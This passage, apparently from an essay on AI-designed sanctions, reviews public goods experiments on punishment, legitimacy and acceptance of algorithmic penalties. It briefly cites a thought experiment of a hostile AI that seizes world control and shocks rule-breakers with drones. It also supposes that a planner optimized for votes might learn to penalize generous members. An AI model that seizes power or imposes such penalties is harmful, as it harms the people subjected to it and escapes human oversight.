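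*A platform account closed for low ratings.* This may be the greatest loss of the four, since a driver or courier can lose most of their income. The company can describe the closure as protecting customers, which would make it an exclusion, or as enforcing its standards, which sounds more like discipline. Ratings also measure conduct imperfectly, because customers may give low scores for traffic or out of prejudice. The case resembles the Austrian lawyer's. Neither the Engel criteria nor the *Mendoza-Martinez* factors would normally apply, since both restrain governments rather than private companies. Whether the closure is a punishment depends largely on its purpose and on the reason the company gives the driver and others.

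A congestion charge is a price for driving into the city centre at a busy hour, and also a tax if the city uses the money for general spending. It can reduce traffic only if it is unwelcome to some drivers, so it passes Hoskins's test for an intended burden. But it involves no condemnation, and drivers who pay it have done nothing wrong. A penalty for driving in without paying is different, because it responds to a broken rule.

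### Can a system that maximizes a score intend or condemn?

Thomsen imagines a hostile AI that has taken over the world in 2092 and uses drones to give electric shocks to anyone who breaks its rules, with longer and stronger shocks for worse violations. The AI can form intentions but has no moral sense, and everyone knows this, so the shocks express no disapproval. Anyone who still calls them punishment has to accept that condemnation is typical of punishment but not essential to it. Anyone who agrees with Feinberg that condemnation is essential has to conclude that the shocks are not punishment.

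Thomsen stipulates that this AI has intentions, but it is much less clear that a planner does. On the usual philosophical account, an agent intends a result if it acts in order to bring that result about, whether as an end or as a means. The 2022 planner's task did not require it to represent how a player would react, and its penalty existed only because training favoured policies that won votes. Natural selection also favours traits for their effects without intending anything. A language model that proposes a fine and explains whom the fine should deter is a harder case.

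People can supply the intention and condemnation that the software lacks. Suppose a town council reads a learned rule, decides that low contributors deserve to lose their share, and enacts the rule for that reason. The council intends the burden and condemns the conduct, even if a program calculates every payment. But if the council doesn't realize that the rule contains a threshold, it can hardly be condemning people for falling below that threshold. Whether a learned penalty counts as punishment may therefore depend on what the people who enacted it understood.

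It would be perverse if an organization could escape due process by remaining ignorant of its own rules. Hart warned against a similar move, which he called a "definitional stop". If punishment by definition applies only to the guilty, then nobody can punish an innocent person, but as Thomsen points out, we still have to ask whether it is acceptable to treat an innocent person in a very similar way. Likewise, even if a planner can't punish, its penalties may still be harmful or unfair.

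### When safeguards are owed

Hoskins gives two separate reasons for safeguards. The first is that it is wrong to condemn and deliberately burden someone who isn't guilty, which is why criminal courts protect defendants even when the likely sentence is light. The second is how much the person could lose, which is why American courts have required stronger proof in some civil cases, such as deportation and involuntary commitment. This reason doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it applies to learned sanctions whether or not they are punishments.

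A working rule can therefore rely on three questions that don't require a theory of machine minds. How much does the person lose? Does the loss depend on a judgment about what that person did? Would the person or others reasonably understand it as blame? The answer to the last question depends more on the social setting than on the software. A low payout that only the recipient sees conveys less blame than the same payout next to their name on a public list of free riders.

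For a small loss without blame, such as a congestion charge, clear terms and a simple way to correct errors are usually enough. If the loss depends on a person's conduct, that person should also be able to find out which conduct counted and dispute the record. If the loss carries blame, somebody should first establish that the person broke a rule they could have known about, even when little money is at stake. A severe loss calls for strong safeguards even if it carries no blame or rests on a prediction instead of past conduct. The people who enact and apply the rule are responsible for providing these safeguards, since the planner can't.

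Under this rule, the same policy can require very different treatment depending on where it is used. A player who misses three rounds of the pool game loses a little money, but a farmer who misses three allocations of irrigation water could lose a year's crop and should be able to challenge the decision before the water stops.

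## When punishment helps a group and when it harms it

Careful procedures can't justify a sanction that leaves everyone poorer, so a designer needs to know whether penalties help a group. Most of the evidence comes from studies of *peer punishment*, in which members of a group pay to reduce each other's earnings.

### The case for punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play the public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member, as in the earlier example with a multiplier of 1.6. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

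In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then assign points to the others. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. One point against a person cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. Students were anonymous, and the screen listed the others in a random order each round, so nobody could build up a reputation. Some students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, and others changed groups every round.

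The students behaved very differently from people who care only about money. Such people would not pay to punish a stranger they will probably never meet again. If everybody reasoned that way, the threat of punishment would be empty and nobody would contribute.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
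| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the others, and punished more heavily the further someone fell short. In the fixed groups, players who lost earnings after giving less than their full 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

Earnings took longer to improve. In the first round, groups earned about 40 percent less with punishment than without it. The fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on and finished about 20 percent ahead. The changing groups needed nine rounds to get ahead and finished with a lead of about 10 percent.

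An example shows why punishment costs so much at first. Suppose three members give 20 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing. The fund pays everyone 24, so the contributors have 24 tokens each, the free rider has 44 and the group has 116. Each contributor then assigns the free rider two points. This costs the contributors 2 tokens each and the free rider 60 percent of 44, or 26.4. That leaves the group with 83.6 tokens, barely more than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed.

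If the free rider gives all 20 tokens from then on, the group earns 128 a round instead of 116. At 12 extra tokens a round, it takes three rounds to recover the 32.4 tokens that the punishment destroyed. Punishment looks better if the contributors would otherwise have stopped contributing too, as people in these games usually do. But the group gains only if free riders respond quickly and it rarely has to punish anyone after that.

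### Punishing people who contribute

Some players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment also punished people who had given more than average. This was too rare there to do much damage, but it was a serious problem in other places.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the price of punishing was simpler, with each token spent taking three from the target. The researchers call punishment *antisocial* if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher.

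This definition compares what the punisher and the target contributed, and ignores motives and group standards. If two members each give 5 tokens out of 20 and one punishes the other, the punishment is antisocial, even though the target gave little. If a member who gave 16 punishes one who gave 15, the punishment is not antisocial, although the target was generous.

Students in different cities punished free riders roughly equally, but they differed widely in how they treated contributors. Antisocial punishment, which is punishing people who gave as much as the punisher or more, was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders.

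| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students contributed more with punishment in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. Contributions did not change reliably in the other five. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed when punishment was possible (a rank correlation of −0.90).

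Low contributors also responded less to punishment in cities where contributors were frequent targets. This makes sense, because a penalty can encourage people to contribute only if contributing helps them avoid it. Someone who expects to lose 6 tokens after giving little and 5 after giving a lot saves only 1 token in penalties by giving a lot. Punishment in such a group may destroy a lot of money while barely discouraging low contributions.

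Herrmann and colleagues compared these results with two national measures. The first was the strength of civic norms, based on how strongly survey respondents condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The second was a rule-of-law index, which covers matters such as the quality of the courts and police. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either measure was low. Punishment of free riders was harsher where civic norms were stronger, but not reliably harsher where the rule of law was stronger.

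Cause and effect are hard to establish from a study of students in 16 cities, because their countries differ in many other ways. In a commentary on the study, Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points to China as an exception, which scores poorly on political rights but had relatively little antisocial punishment.

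### Why people punish contributors

Revenge is the most obvious explanation. Free riders who lose money to punishment may guess that contributors were responsible and punish them in return. In the 16 cities taken together, students punished contributors more after being punished in the previous round. But the effect was clear in only seven cities and weak in two more.

Those students did not know who had punished them, so any revenge was blind. The economist Nikos Nikiforakis has studied what happens when players can identify their punishers, which makes targeted revenge possible. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, cite his work when they distinguish blind from targeted revenge, and they ruled out the targeted kind by not telling their players who had punished them. Targeted revenge could do more harm because contributors who expect it have a reason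 not to punish free riders. Hiding the punisher's identity removes that reason, but the students' blind revenge shows that punished players can still be angry.

Revenge can't explain why people punish someone who has done nothing to them. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani, 2016) tested for such punishment in a two-player game. One player could steal 20 cents from the other, who could then pay 10 cents to take 30 cents from the first. American participants seldom punished partners who hadn't stolen. Indian participants punished more overall, and they punished thieves and non-thieves about equally often unless the theft had left them poorer than their partner.

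The researchers suggest that people sometimes punish to improve their relative position. A player who pays 10 cents to take 30 cents from another gains 20 cents relative to that player, whatever the other player did. The same incentive exists in Herrmann and colleagues' game, where spending one token removes three from the other player. The national comparison is less secure because it rests on 176 decisions by Indian users and 962 by American users of one crowdsourcing website.

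People might also punish whoever stands out. If so, a generous person in a selfish group would be as likely a target as a selfish person in a generous group. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with about 1,000 participants in total. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma with computer-controlled partners, 60 percent of whom cooperated in one condition and 40 percent in the other. The researchers told participants in advance what most partners would do.

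Conformity explained part of the pattern. Cooperators punished defectors more when most partners cooperated. But defectors also punished cooperators more when cooperation was common, the opposite of what conformity predicts. The researchers think defectors may resent "do-gooders" who make them look bad, especially when there are many do-gooders, but the experiments did not measure resentment. Pressure to conform may also be stronger in larger groups than in pairs.

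These motives can coexist, and none explains the whole pattern. A designer may be able to prevent targeted revenge by hiding who punished whom, but that would do nothing about rivalry or resentment of generous people.

### Unpredictable penalties

Herrmann and colleagues' comparison does not establish whether unreliable institutions cause people to punish contributors. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) tested part of this question in *The cost of noise* by making punishment less predictable for some groups in an experiment with 320 people from 41 countries. In the control groups, each coin spent on punishment removed exactly 3 coins from the target. In the noisiest groups, it removed a random amount between 0 and 6, so the average penalty per coin stayed the same.

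Players in the noisiest groups punished more often and contributed less than players in the control groups, and spent more than twice as much on antisocial punishment (0.93 coins a round instead of 0.42). Each player started the round with 10 coins and would have kept them all if nobody had contributed or punished. Players in the control groups, where punishment had predictable effects, earned an average of 10.1 coins a round, about what they would have had with no cooperation. Unpredictable punishment left players in the noisiest groups much worse off, with an average of 5.6 coins.

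The researchers suggest that unpredictable penalties feel unfair, provoke anger, and weaken the connection between what people do and what happens to them. The experiment was not designed to test these explanations. It does show that a change in how penalties work can increase antisocial punishment, so culture may not be the only cause of the differences between cities.

### Enforcing a harmful norm

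Groups can also do harm even when they punish exactly the people they mean to punish. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the public goods game so that contributing was wasteful. In one version, each unit put in the fund became 0.8 units, shared among four players, so giving nothing was best for both the individual and the group.

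Without punishment, players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round. With punishment they contributed 3.4, and most of the punishment went from high contributors to low ones. The group lost a fifth of the extra 2.7 units each player contributed per round. Over 20 rounds, that loss came to 10.8 units per player, not counting what players spent on punishing or lost from being punished.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed other people the instructions and asked how appropriate each contribution was. They paid participants for picking the most common answer, so that the answers would reflect what people thought others believed. More than half rated giving nothing as "very inappropriate". People seem to have brought a sensible norm of sharing into a game where sharing was harmful, and punishment then sustained the norm.

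Most of this punishment was not antisocial by Herrmann and colleagues' definition, because the targets had given less than the punishers. But the targets were doing what was best for the group. The definition works only where contributing helps the group, so a designer has to establish whether it does before deciding who deserves a penalty.

A different change to the game made punishment more useful. Fatas and Mateu had students in Valencia play either the usual game or a "weakest link" version, in which the group's return depended on the smallest contribution. Punishment did little good in the usual game, but in the weakest-link version players punished less, contributed substantially more and earned more. Low contributors in that version gain nothing from the others' generosity, so they may give little out of caution rather than selfishness. Antisocial punishment was rare, though the students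 came from the same city. The rounds with punishment came second in both versions, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Hundreds of versions of the same game

Experiments like these usually change one feature at a time, which makes it hard to tell which features matter most or whether one feature's effect depends on another. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size (2 to 20 players) and game length (1 to 30 rounds). They also varied whether players could chat or reward each other, how much they knew about each other's earnings, and how much punishment cost the punisher and took from the person punished.

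The researchers tested 360 conditions with 7,100 people. The conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish each other. In the first wave, the researchers ran one game in each of 320 conditions to cover as many combinations as possible. In the second, they ran 40 new conditions 8 to 12 times each to check the patterns from the first.

To compare such different games, the researchers used a measure called *normalized efficiency*, which can be written as

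$$E = \frac{W - W_{\text{none}}}{W_{\text{full}} - W_{\text{none}}}$$

where *W* is what the group earned, *W*<sub>none</sub> what it would have earned if nobody had contributed, and *W*<sub>full</sub> what it would have earned if everyone had contributed everything. In the earlier example with one free rider, these last two totals are 80 and 128. The group's 116 tokens give it an efficiency of 0.75 before punishment, and the 83.6 tokens afterwards give it 0.08. Its members contributed 75 percent of their tokens in either case.

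| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment increased contributions but on average reduced what groups earned, although in the second wave the fall in efficiency narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If players can't punish or reward each other, efficiency is the share of coins they contribute, which is why the figures for contributions and efficiency are so close without punishment. With punishment, players in the first wave contributed 80 percent of their coins, but efficiency was only 0.63. The gap of 0.17 roughly measures the efficiency lost to punishment.

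The effects of punishment varied widely around the averages. In the first wave, they ranged from a 44 percent loss of efficiency (0.78 to 0.44) to a 43 percent gain (0.56 to 0.80). Each condition had only one game, so these figures come from clusters of similar conditions. In the more precise second wave, the worst result was again a 44 percent loss, but the best was a 29 percent gain. The most extreme results in noisy data are partly due to luck, and the researchers estimate that real differences between conditions explain only about a third of the variation. Even so, punishment clearly helped some groups and harmed others.

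### What predicts help or harm

Alsobay and colleagues trained several statistical models on the first wave to predict how well groups with punishment would do in the second. The models used the game's features and the results of the matching groups without punishment. The best model explained 53 percent of the variation. The average forecasts of 53 academics and of 500 laypeople explained almost none, and no individual forecaster beat the model. With only 20 pairs of conditions to predict, the model's lead over the academics' average was just short of statistical significance.

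The researchers then examined which features the best model relied on.

| Feature of the game | Effect on how well groups do with punishment |
|---|---|
| Players can chat | Better, and by far the strongest predictor |
| Players can also reward each other | Better |
| Each contribution returns more to every member | Slightly better |
| More rounds | Better only if players can chat, and less so if they see each other's earnings |
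| Coins start in the fund and players withdraw them | Better if players can withdraw any amount, worse if they must withdraw all or nothing |
| What punishment removes relative to its cost | Almost no effect on the predictions |

When the researchers scrambled the information about chat, the model's errors grew by 60 percent, more than three times the increase from scrambling any other feature. They suggest that talking lets players agree on what everyone should give and coordinate who punishes whom. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test what players used the chat for.

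No single feature determines whether punishment will help or harm a group. Letting players chat makes punishment more likely to help, especially in a long game, but doesn't guarantee a gain. The result for longer games appears to conflict with Fehr and Gächter's experiment, in which players could not talk but still benefited from punishment after several rounds. That experiment tested only one combination of features, though, which may have been a favourable one. A designer would do better to run a matched trial with and without the sanction than to rely on an expert's intuition or a famous experiment.

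### From peers to a planner

Almost all of this evidence concerns people punishing each other. Under a central rule, no member has to pay for enforcement, and nobody can use the rule to take private revenge. Herrmann and colleagues see the damage from antisocial punishment as a further reason why modern societies leave punishment to the state. Centralized sanctions raise questions about whether people will accept them, but the average loss that Alsobay and colleagues measured should not be used to predict the effect of a planner's sanctions.

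The 2022 planner only moved money between players, so higher contributions always meant higher total earnings. In other designs, contributions and welfare can diverge. They will if a fine is destroyed instead of going to someone else, if monitoring is expensive, or if an excluded person could have used what they lost. They can diverge even without a penalty in the 2025 pool game, where anything players return beyond what refills the pool is wasted.

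A designer who rewards a planner for raising contributions may therefore get a harsh rule that makes people poorer. A better measure is what members have left after all penalties and enforcement costs, compared with a similar group without the sanction. The comparison should last as long as the rule is meant to, since punishment in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups would have looked like a failure after three rounds and a success after ten. The two Koster studies rewarded votes and total earnings instead of contributions. But total earnings can rise while some members lose money, so designers also need to check how each member fares.

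The results on unpredictable punishment may apply more directly to a planner. Players in the pool game who were excluded without explanation after a generous return may have felt much as if they had received a random penalty. The comparison is loose because Salahshour and colleagues varied the size of a punishment, not who received it, but it is a reason to test whether people can predict what a planner will do to them.

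The training data also matter. Alsobay and colleagues offer their data, which include more than 15,000 punishment decisions, for training models of human behaviour, and Herrmann and colleagues have made theirs public. Suppose a developer trains a network to punish as people do and puts it in charge of penalties. If the data come from a place where people often punish contributors, a network that imitates them accurately will punish contributors too, and on a larger scale than any one resentful player could.

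A planner that learns by optimization could also learn antisocial punishment, though less directly. If it trains on virtual players who resent generous members and vote accordingly, it may win votes by cutting those members' shares. This is a prediction, and the existing planners are not evidence for it, because people in both Koster studies could not punish each other. A planner could also err in the opposite direction. The pool game's human players came from the UK and the USA, and Boston and Nottingham were among the cities with the least antisocial punishment. Training on virtual players based on such people could lead a planner to underestimate resentment or revenge elsewhere.

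Developers can look for the first problem before training by checking whether the penalties in their records fall as contributions rise. To check the planner itself, they will need a different definition of antisocial punishment, because a planner contributes nothing and Herrmann and colleagues' definition would make every penalty it imposes antisocial. It is more useful to compare members and see whether someone lost more than another member who started with the same amount and contributed less.

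## Why people accept or resist a sanction

A sanction that would help a group can still fail if people ignore it, fight it or leave. They are more likely to accept it if they think whoever imposed it had the right to. Social scientists call this belief *perceived legitimacy*, and it is different from actually having the right. A man in a stolen uniform who persuades drivers that they owe him a parking fine has perceived legitimacy but no right to the money. A properly elected council can have the right to set parking fines even if residents think it doesn't.

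Experiments can measure what people believe and how they behave, but whether an authority has a right to rule is a moral and legal question. Even perceived legitimacy is hard to measure, because people also obey for other reasons. A driver might pay a fine to avoid a bigger one, or because everybody else pays.

### Choosing to live with sanctions

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose whether to play under sanctions. Their 84 participants played in seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose a public goods game with or without sanctions, then played only with the members of their group who had made the same choice. They could contribute up to 20 tokens to a fund, which grew by 60 percent. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Players who had chosen sanctions could spend these on each other, and each token spent either added one to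 another player's earnings or removed three.

| | First round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing sanctions | 36.9% | 92.9% |
| Average contribution with sanctions | 13.0 | 19.3 |
| Average contribution without | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings with sanctions | 39.2 | 51.4 |
| Average earnings without | 44.3 | 41.9 |

Players who chose the version of the game with sanctions earned slightly less in the first round than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. But players could see the average earnings in both versions, and most of them moved to the one with sanctions once it became more profitable.

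Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of the laboratories, the results met all the criteria set in advance. In Oxford, only 63.9 percent of players chose sanctions in the final round, and the earnings advantage in Oxford and Warsaw was too small to be statistically reliable. The early reluctance did not reappear, since more than half the players in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round. Those players earned less that round than the others did.

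Money alone could explain why people moved, so the experiment is weak evidence that they thought anyone was entitled to punish them. Some may also have moved for the rewards. A player who disliked the sanctions could leave in the next round at no cost, which citizens and employees can rarely do.

### Who holds the power to punish

A group can also give one person the power to punish. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* tests this in a game where players have imperfect information. The monopoly ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation.

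How the punisher gets the power seems to matter. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could hand their punishment power to someone else. Ordinary peer punishment failed to stop free riding in the game, but groups that could transfer power kept cooperating. Cooperators who did not want to punish gave their power to people willing to use it for the group.

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, compared elected punishers with punishers picked by lot. They had 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 existing producer cooperatives play a variant of the public goods game in which a monitor could impose sanctions. The farmers responded more to the authority of an elected monitor than to that of a randomly chosen one. Baldassarri and Grossman attribute part of people's cooperation to the legitimacy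 that some individuals gain from their position. But an election also changes who gets the position, so such comparisons have to separate respect for the office from respect for the person who won it.

*Elections and collective action* reports that introducing elections for clan chiefs in Liberia did not significantly improve most kinds of collective action. People took part in more protests and riots and contributed less to collective projects.

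### A fine that people voted for

People can also vote on the sanction itself, and some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that this improves compliance. Farmers break irrigation rules less often if they made the rules themselves, and tax evasion is lower in Swiss cantons with more democratic participation. But communities that write their own rules may have been more cooperative from the start.

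Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) avoided this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*. Participants in groups of four played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing partners within the group. Each group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The table shows a player's payoff in points, with 50 points worth a dollar.

| Player's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
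|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

The fine of 12 points makes cooperation a slightly better reply to cooperation than defection is, but someone who cooperates with a defector still loses 30 points. A player who cares only about money therefore gains by cooperating only if the other player is more than about 94 percent (30/32) likely to cooperate. The fine can work only if people expect it to change what others do.

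After the vote, a computer randomly chose whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it randomly chose whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether the group or the computer had made the decision, then played ten more rounds. This let the researchers compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs. The fine increased cooperation 40 percent more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

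Players could also have learned from a successful vote that others in their group wanted to cooperate. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this explanation and found it did not account for the difference. *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* uses "democracy premium" for whatever difference remains after accounting for the type of people who choose a rule and the signal their votes send.

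Everyone in the experiment voted, so being asked for an opinion can't explain the premium. The groups differed in whether their votes counted. But the comparison groups had just seen a computer discard their votes, and some of the premium may reflect their annoyance at that.

The researchers designed this fine, the players voted it in and software applied it. People might also comply more with an AI-designed sanction if they vote it in. In the 2022 experiment, the players' votes for the AI-designed rule showed which rule they preferred, but not whether voting made them comply more. Dal Bó and colleagues also avoided the words "fine" and "tax" in their instructions, so their result may not extend to a sanction that openly blames people.

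### Fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities use fair procedures. On this account, people may accept a decision that goes against them if the official listens to them, applies the rules neutrally and treats them with respect. Fair treatment makes the authority seem legitimate, and people who see it that way obey it even when they are unlikely to get caught.

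The main criticism of the evidence is that much of it is correlational. Surveys ask people how fairly the police or courts behave and how often they break the law. People who think the police are fair tend to report obeying the law more, but a general respect for authority could cause both answers. Breaking the law could also lead to unpleasant encounters with the police, which make them seem less fair. So the surveys don't establish that a fairer procedure would increase compliance. The experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues avoids this problem by varying the procedure at random, but it tested only one aspect of procedure, with small sums at stake.

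Researchers can also vary the punisher's neutrality. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee for the job, but not when they profited from the punishments. A computer program does not benefit from the fines it imposes, but the company that runs it may keep the money, and the people who pay may reasonably ask who profits.

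In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments in which people rated legal proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed if the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or if its decisions were easier to interpret. People may therefore object to an AI judge partly because they expect poor procedure from it.

### An arbitrary rule from ChatGPT

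*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether 977 Americans would follow a rule just because an AI system set it. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to save the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and others that another user of the same recruitment website had.

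Following the rule cost participants 12 coins, or $1.20. The researchers paid each participant for only one of four tasks, chosen at random, so the expected loss was about 30 cents. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and harmed nobody. This removed two common reasons for obeying, incentives and concern for others, and left respect for rules and other people's expectations.

People were about as likely to follow ChatGPT's rule (64.3 percent) as the human's (63.9 percent), though the researchers had predicted that more would follow the human's. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of 6.7 percentage points or more.

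Other people's opinions mattered much more. About 44 percent of participants said they would follow the rule if at most 20 percent of the others disapproved of breaking it, whether ChatGPT or a person had set it. If more than 80 percent disapproved, 74 percent said they would follow ChatGPT's rule and 80 percent the person's, but that difference was not statistically significant. Roughly a third said they would follow the rule whatever the others thought.

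Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to another user, with average ratings of 3.9 and 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 11. Those who felt closer to whoever had set their rule were more willing to follow it in hypothetical cases, but not reliably more likely to follow it in the task itself. Neither trust in the rule setter nor attitudes towards AI explained who complied.

People may obey a trivial rule without caring much who made it, so compliance with a rule attributed to ChatGPT doesn't show that they regard ChatGPT as a legitimate authority. In related work, Suri and colleagues found similar compliance whether they attributed the rule to the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or a stranger. Saying that ChatGPT "set" the rule also overstates its role. The researchers wrote the rule and asked ChatGPT in 100 separate chats whether it would adopt it, and it agreed in 45, so people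 designed the rule and ChatGPT at most enacted it.

The experiment also had no penalty, so it is only indirect evidence about sanctions. Bai, Wei and Xue (2023) registered a plan for a closer test in *Digital punishment*. Players of a public goods game would rate each other, and a model trained on those ratings would then score them. In some versions, players with low scores would lose money.

### A human or a computer punisher

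In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) let people who had broken a rule choose whether a computer or a person would punish them. In each round, four players received 200 points each and could contribute them to a project. Each point contributed returned half a point to each of the four players. A fifth person, the observer, contributed nothing. Anyone who gave less than the full 200 points faced a penalty and had to choose between the computer and the observer. The game lasted 20 rounds, and the groups changed every round.

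The three treatments differed in what players knew about the penalty and how much freedom the punisher had.

| Treatment | Penalty for giving 100 points | How the computer set it | How the observer set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 95 | Followed a table | Followed the same table |
| Two possible penalties | 95 or 150 | Picked one at random | Chose one |
| Unannounced penalty | Unknown to the player in advance | Subtracted "some points" | Subtracted "some points" |

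With the fixed penalty, free riding left players worse off. A player who gave 100 points instead of 200 gained 50 before the penalty and then lost 95 to it. Players contributed about 160 points on average, with no reliable difference between treatments.

Players who had broken the rule preferred the computer when they had held back a lot and were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected an observer to be harsher on the worst offenders, but the computer chose at random, so someone who had contributed nothing had the same chance of the milder penalty as someone who had contributed nearly everything. Such a player may choose a machine to avoid being judged, rather than because they believe it has the authority to punish.

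Players generally rated penalties from the computer and the observer as equally fair. The exception was the treatment with two possible penalties, where players rated the milder one as fairer if it came from the observer. Only players in that treatment knew that the observer had decided against a specific harsher penalty, whereas the computer's mild penalties were due to chance. When the penalty was fixed, the observer had no choice to make, and when it was unannounced, players could not tell what harsher penalty they had avoided.

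Players rated only the punisher they had chosen, so those who rated the observer may already have favoured human judgment. But then they should have rated the observer's severe penalties as fairer too, and they did not. If people give credit for leniency only when they think somebody chose it, a planner may get little gratitude for readmitting an excluded player with a generous offer.

The observers could also hand the decision to the computer. They were usually reluctant, but less so when they had no say over the size of the penalty. Acceptance of automated punishment therefore also depends on the officials it replaces, who may be more willing to give up routine calculations than their discretion.

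People may also expect a machine to be a better deterrent. *Perceptions of Justice* (2025) asked people about punishments for leaving dog waste in the street and for lighting fires in dry areas. Overall, people thought the same punishment would deter more if an AI system imposed it instead of a judge. The difference was statistically significant only for dog waste.

### Letting an algorithm divide the money

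The planners in earlier sections penalized people by changing how much they received, so preferences about redistribution matter too. Several studies had found that people dislike machines making moral decisions, but *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) found the opposite for decisions about participants' own earnings.

The study had 362 participants, a few of whom served as human decision makers. The others earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. The researchers paired these players, and in two of the five treatments each player chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. The human decision maker received a flat fee and was told to be fair. The algorithm used a survey in which 506 people had said what a fair division would be.

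Players chose the algorithm over a human decision maker about 63 percent of the time. To test whether they were avoiding human bias, the researchers told some players whether the decision maker shared their taste in paintings, a possible reason for favouritism. This made almost no difference. Even players who might have been favoured, because the decision maker shared their taste but not the other player's, chose the algorithm 63 percent of the time.

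However, players were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions than with people's, although they considered them equally fair. They tolerated decisions that followed a principle they didn't share, such as equal shares or rewards for effort, but reacted strongly against decisions that fitted no principle. The algorithm made more of those because it chose outcomes by probability. If one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, it had about a 76 percent chance of leaving the tokens as they were and a 22 percent chance of splitting them equally. It could therefore reward effort for one pair and ignore it for the next.

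Training a planner to win votes or maximize earnings doesn't ensure that it follows a principle people recognize. Players might welcome the planner in advance and then resent its decisions, so a survey taken before anyone has lost money could badly overestimate acceptance.

### What acceptance can and cannot show

Many people may follow a rule even when it is pointless. Nearly two thirds of the participants in the coins experiment gave up money to follow a rule that helped nobody, so a similar rate of compliance with a learned sanction would not be evidence that the sanction is justified. People can also sincerely support a harmful rule, as Abbink and colleagues found when players punished each other for failing to make wasteful contributions.

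Perceived fairness can also rise while the decisions stay the same. A company could add a hearing to its automated penalties and never change a penalty as a result. If people judged the process by its appearance, they would accept it more readily without being any better protected. High overall approval can also hide a lack of support among the people who bear the penalty. If a rule takes money from one member in ten and shares it among the other nine, a survey could find 90 percent approval even if nobody who lost money approved.

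Resistance doesn't prove that a sanction is wrong either, since a free rider has an obvious reason to dislike a penalty for free riding. None of these experiments can show whether consent can justify punishment, which is a separate moral question.

Acceptance is still worth measuring, because people who reject a sanction may evade it, retaliate or leave, and their complaints can reveal errors that the designer missed. In a useful trial, researchers would tell participants the rule and that an AI system designed it, and would separately report the answers of those who lost money. They could also include a comparison group with an arbitrary rule that costs just as much to follow, to estimate how many people would have obeyed almost any rule.

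## Sanctions among AI agents

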